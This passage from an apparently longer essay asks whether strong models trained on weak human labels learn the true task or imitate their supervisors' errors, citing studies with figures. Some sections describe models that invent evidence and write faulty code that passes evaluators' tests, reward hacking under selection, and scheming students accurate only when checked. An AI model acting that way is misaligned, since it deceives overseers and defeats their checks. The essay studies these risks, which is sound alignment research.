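After 50 labels, this adds up to 30.5 nats, which outweighs prior odds of more than ten trillion to one against the simulator. Fewer mistakes slow the process down:

| Wrong labels | Average evidence per label for the simulator | Labels that outweigh odds of ten trillion to one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 nats | about 49 |
| 10% | 0.33 nats | about 92 |
| 5% | 0.20 nats | about 151 |
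| 1% | 0.06 nats | about 535 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

In the two-task example, 30% of the labels were also wrong, but the student could identify the right task from them with near certainty. The results differ because the student in that example had no hypothesis about the supervisor.

The calculation assumes a perfect simulator. If the student predicted the supervisor's labels only 85% of the time, each label would provide 0.19 nats of evidence, and overcoming the same odds would take about 159 labels. If it predicted them no more than 70% of the time, the simulator would have no advantage over the true task. Gradient descent also does not weigh hypotheses by Bayes's rule, so the calculation shows that training favors simulating the supervisor but does not predict when a real model would start doing so.

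### How well models predict human mistakes

Models trained on records of human behaviour can predict it well. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a Llama model called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, predicted new participants' choices better than specialized cognitive models did and generalized to new tasks. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a later model whose training and evaluation data include 1.4 million individual decisions. Chiron predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better, in relative terms, than leading general-purpose models.

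Without such training, models are much worse at it. *StudentSim* (2026) discusses a "competence paradox" in which a capable model told to act like someone with partial knowledge tends to fall back on its own knowledge and reasoning. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) measured this with records of real school students. On the Brazilian exam ENEM, the weakest third of students averaged 22% and the strongest third 61%. A model instructed to play these students scored 83% for both groups, while the trained simulator scored 15% for the weakest third and 68% for the strongest.

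Fine-tuning on a human supervisor's labels means training on records of a person's judgements, which is the step that made imitation work. Models may therefore learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, even though they don't copy human mistakes by default.

Even the trained simulator reproduced only 31.5% and 56.5% of the real errors with the right structure in two sets of tutoring dialogues. If a student model predicted its supervisors' errors with similar accuracy, it would drop many of them and keep the rest. However, the errors in the dialogues came from school students, and expert supervisors' errors may be easier or harder to predict.

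### The student already knows the task

There is direct evidence that a model's knowledge of a task can exceed that of the people who label it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) had models produce their own labels. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. On a test of common misconceptions, a model fine-tuned on its own labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one fine-tuned on true labels. For checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%.

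If a task is already this accessible, the teacher's labels only need to identify it. Burns and colleagues found that making a task more prominent in the student also improves training on weak labels. Before training on weak preference labels, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any information about which replies people had preferred. The student then recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the performance gap. When they also used true labels to choose when to stop training, it recovered about 30% to 40% of the gap, on a task where plain training usually recovered 10%.

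Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task on which their method had to fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have learned this preference from pretraining, and the labels it generated were no better than chance. Many things people want from an AI system are partly like this. General ideas such as honesty are common in text, but a particular organization's view of an acceptable risk may not be. If it isn't, the model has to learn it from the labels, along with their mistakes.

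The concern about human-level answers in the pretraining data also applies here. Burns and colleagues partly addressed it with their image experiment, in which the students had learned from pictures without category labels and still outperformed AlexNet. This shows that a model doesn't need to have seen the answers before. But recognizing objects in photographs is easy for people, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that no person has.

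### The number of labels and the stopping time suit the task

Human labels are expensive and fine-tuning is usually short, and both limit how closely a student can imitate its supervisors. But early stopping works only if the student learns the task before it learns the supervisors' mistakes.

That order may be reversed when a human opinion is more prominent in the model than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels or only labels from an easier task. In one test, a model had to choose the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. Adding a sentence that said a professor believed one of the two, picked at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements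 were factually correct, and nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. None of these methods trains on a weak teacher's labels, but a student with the same tendency would learn the wrong pattern first, and stopping training earlier would not help.

There is also a general argument that the effect must fail as the gap between teacher and student grows. A powerful enough student can represent its teacher completely, including its mistakes. With enough labels, no other hypothesis fits as well, so the student learns to imitate the teacher.

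A student probably has to be much stronger than its teacher to simulate it, because knowing everything the teacher knows is not enough. If a teacher picks one of two rules at random for each label, a student that knows both rules still can't match the teacher's label probabilities unless it can also represent the switching between them. Some students may therefore be strong enough to do the task better than their teacher but too weak to simulate it. A superhuman model trained on human text could be strong enough to simulate its human supervisors.

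One response is to cap the total influence of the weak labels. Suppose that, however many there are, they count for no more than 16 labels with a 30% error rate. At the cap, they would still favour the right task over its opposite by more than 200 to 1, as in the two-task example. A simulator that started at ten trillion to one against would remain at more than 500 million to one against. But the cap works only if the simulator starts out improbable enough, and nobody knows these odds for a real model. If they were 1,000 to 1 against, the simulator would end up more probable than the right task.

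### The teacher is better than chance

People do much better than chance on many important tasks, and more time or expertise would help them on others. A few experiments with real human labels show where this no longer holds.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues chose a task on which models are far better than people: deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote and which a woman wrote. Five annotators labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8% accuracy and scored 60% on test pairs. A pretrained model reached about 80% with either true labels or labels it had generated itself, but did worse with the human labels in its prompt.

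The result agrees with the theory of choosing between known tasks. At 53.8% accuracy, the average label carries only about 0.012 nats of evidence for the right task over its opposite, and all 48 together favour the right task by less than 2 to 1. If the mistakes were random, several thousand labels of the same quality might have been enough. The experiment therefore shows that 48 poor labels are too few, but it doesn't show that human labels can't elicit this ability.

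The same researchers used crowdworkers' judgements of which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless. A model trained on one human judgement per comparison agreed with the majority of four people on 65.5% of test comparisons. Training on the model's own labels raised this to 68.0%. They also trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with high-quality human labels and one with self-made labels. A production reward model gave the two about the same average score. The version trained with self-made labels scored higher on chat and safety, and the version trained with human labels scored higher on mathematics and code. Both comparisons used human judgement, or a model standing in for it, as the standard, so neither can show that a student surpasses people in general.

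Training can also make teachers less accurate. In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the evaluators' error rate on two-choice questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing, after the model had trained on a reward that imitated human judgements of such questions. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model barely became more accurate, but it learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

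The evaluators had little time and the models were small by current standards, so the exact numbers would differ in other settings. But all the theorems treat the teacher as fixed, and the result shows that in practice a person's accuracy can depend on what the student has learned to produce.

| Condition | More plausible when | Less plausible when |
|---|---|---|
| The student can learn the true task | The answer depends on facts the model already uses | The answer depends on wishes that nobody has written down |
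| Wrong labels have correct neighbours | People slip through haste | People lack the ability to judge |
| Human errors lie outside the representation | Labellers make unrelated mistakes | Labellers share a bias visible in the input |
| The student already knows the task | A few examples bring out good answers | The task is an unusual preference |
| Label number and stopping time are suitable | The truth is more prominent than opinion | Opinion is more prominent than the truth |
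| The teacher is better than chance | People have time and ways to check | The model has trained to win their approval |

### Labels from easy cases

If people make mistakes only on hard cases, they could label only the easy ones and rely on the student to generalize to the rest. This removes the wrong labels, which push the student towards imitating people. The student could still learn either the simulator or the translator, because both give the right answers on easy cases, as the vault example shows.

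The evidence on whether models generalize from easy to hard cases is mixed. Hase and colleagues earlier found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them, divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, and trained models on one level at a time. The models generalized best to neighbouring levels and less well as the gap grew. Training on a distant level sometimes made a model perform worse than it did without that training.

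On most datasets, their measure of difficulty correlated weakly or not at all with school grade, expert ratings and similar measures of what people find difficult. Their result is therefore less discouraging than it first appears, because human supervisors would label what is easy for people, and those examples could cover the whole range of difficulty for a model. However, all six datasets consist of questions whose answers people know, so generalization to questions beyond human ability remains untested.

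Canavan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and used it to rank sequences of computer commands by how malicious they were. A malicious sequence ranked above a safe one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. But when the prompt asked for facts, the rankings from the same approach also followed political leaning.

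### Oversight that improves the teacher

People can supervise better by having one model criticize another's answer or break a task into parts they can check. Burns and colleagues regard this as complementary to weak-to-strong generalization, because it improves the labels that the student generalizes from.

In the theories, better labels reduce the teacher's blind spots, which otherwise limit the student however many labels it gets. But if the assisting model resembles the student, its remaining mistakes are more likely to lie within the student's representation. Machine mistakes that the student keeps may then replace human mistakes that it would have dropped. The total error can still be much smaller, but the student would improve less on its teacher.

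Filtering the labels is harder with human teachers. The filter in *Trust Functions* uses the teacher model's internal features, which a human labeller doesn't have, so a filter for human labels would have to use confidence ratings or response times instead. Labellers may also become less accurate when the data become unfamiliar, the situation that Jeon and colleagues set out to imitate, and may not notice their mistakes.

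Another approach is to tell the student what is wrong with its supervisor. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. They want the student to attribute the mistakes in its training signal to the evaluator described in the prompt, so that it stops repeating them when the description changes.

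They tested this in two small experiments:

- A model trained on news articles written from four political viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. Each prompt stated the viewpoint. In use, the prompt asked for "unbiased" writing, a label that never occurred in training.
- A model trained by reinforcement learning to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was right. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. In use, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

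| | Training without descriptions | Training with shuffled descriptions | Training with correct descriptions | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |

Correct descriptions helped in both experiments, and the results with shuffled descriptions show that the extra text alone was not the reason. In the first experiment, the method undid a little under half of the damage from the biased data. The original model, which had never been trained on that data, was still the most even-handed. In the second, the average combines six runs in which the model learned to follow the description with three in which it stayed as agreeable as before.

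The training signals were synthetic, so the results are not yet evidence about human supervisors. The setup of the second experiment also favoured the method. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator. With the less suggestible evaluators, honesty therefore already earned the higher reward, so the model only had to extend a trend in its training data. Applying the method to human labels would require describing how the labellers err, which is hardest for their least visible mistakes.

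### Answers that a machine can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead of a person, such as by verifying a formal proof line by line or running code against tests. The labels are then correct about whatever the program checks, and weak supervision is unnecessary.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions had left some conventions open, so the researchers accepted each convention the agents had used.

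A machine check is therefore no more reliable than the question and answer key that people supply. Training against a key that accepted only one convention could have penalized legitimate answers. Comparing a capable model's answers with the key can expose such faults if someone can settle the disagreements, but it can't expose a mistake that the model shares with the people who wrote the key.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that little of physics takes this form. Researchers have to construct a theory, ask the right questions of it, and turn those questions into calculations before they have an answer they can check. In AI safety, the equivalent of a calculation might be whether a program passes its tests. Whether the program is safe to run is an earlier question, and it has no checkable answer.

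### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

The best evidence against the argument from a growing gap is the finding by Burns and colleagues that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. This trend did not reverse across the very wide range of model sizes they tested.

The objection is that human mistakes may be easier for a large model to imitate than small models' mistakes. Large students copied patterns in the labels when those patterns were easy to imitate, as in the experiment with hints in the prompt. The trend could therefore continue for small-model teachers but not for human ones.

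Burns and colleagues suggested a test that could separate these possibilities, in which third-grade children label data for the strongest available models. The children would make the kinds of mistakes humans make, and adults would know the right answers. If larger student models copied fewer of the children's mistakes too, the reply would be much stronger. The study of blog posts also had weak annotators and known correct answers, but it used only 48 labels and did not vary the size of the student model.

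### Average error and rare disasters

Suppose all the conditions hold. The theorems then bound the student's average error, which may not be what matters most.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 decisions could cause a disaster. The human supervisor gets 1,000 of the decisions wrong but none of those 10. The student gets 100 wrong, including all 10. The student's error rate is 1%, compared with the supervisor's 10%, which is a large gain by the measure used in every theorem about classification error. Weighting the dangerous decisions more heavily would help, but someone has to recognize them first.

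Christiano argues in *Low-stakes alignment* that average performance is good enough if each individual decision is low-stakes. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but continued retraining on new data corrects it, and the total harm from its mistakes stays small. Guarantees of this kind exist for convex losses, but little of interest has been proved for neural networks. With a weak supervisor, retraining corrects only the mistakes the supervisor can see.

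Rare errors become common when a system selects for them. Suppose a student serves as a reward model and misjudges 1% of answers drawn at random. Another system generates 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score. If misjudged answers get inflated scores that put them above all the others, the system returns a misjudged answer whenever the 100 include one. This happens 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the time, even though the reward model's average error has not changed. Burns and colleagues list this kind of optimization pressure as something future work should test.

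### Students that behave differently when nobody can check

The theorems describe a student trained to fit labels, possibly with regularization or early stopping, and they apply to inputs like those that people labelled. If people label only programs of up to 1,000 lines, the bounds don't cover programs of a million lines. A student could behave well on the short programs and do anything on the long ones without affecting its training loss.

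A student with aims of its own could recognize when people can check its answers and be accurate only then. The hope that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour, which one might have for an ordinary student, could then fail. Canavan and colleagues mention such scheming models as a problem that their tests leave out. Measuring misfit on new inputs or changing irrelevant details would not reliably detect the problem either, because the student could treat these tests as checks too.

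### Premises that only true labels can verify

Each condition can be tested, but the decisive tests need true labels, which people can't reliably provide for a superhuman task. Practitioners can therefore run these tests only on substitutes, such as easier questions or tasks where experts know the answers and the chosen supervisors do not. A good result shows that the conditions held for those supervisors and that task. Applying it to the superhuman task requires assuming that the mistakes people make on problems beyond their ability resemble those they make on problems within it.

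Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure of this assumption could go unnoticed. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The method could do well on every available benchmark and still miss the real cases, and nobody would have the labels needed to discover the failure until the damage was done.
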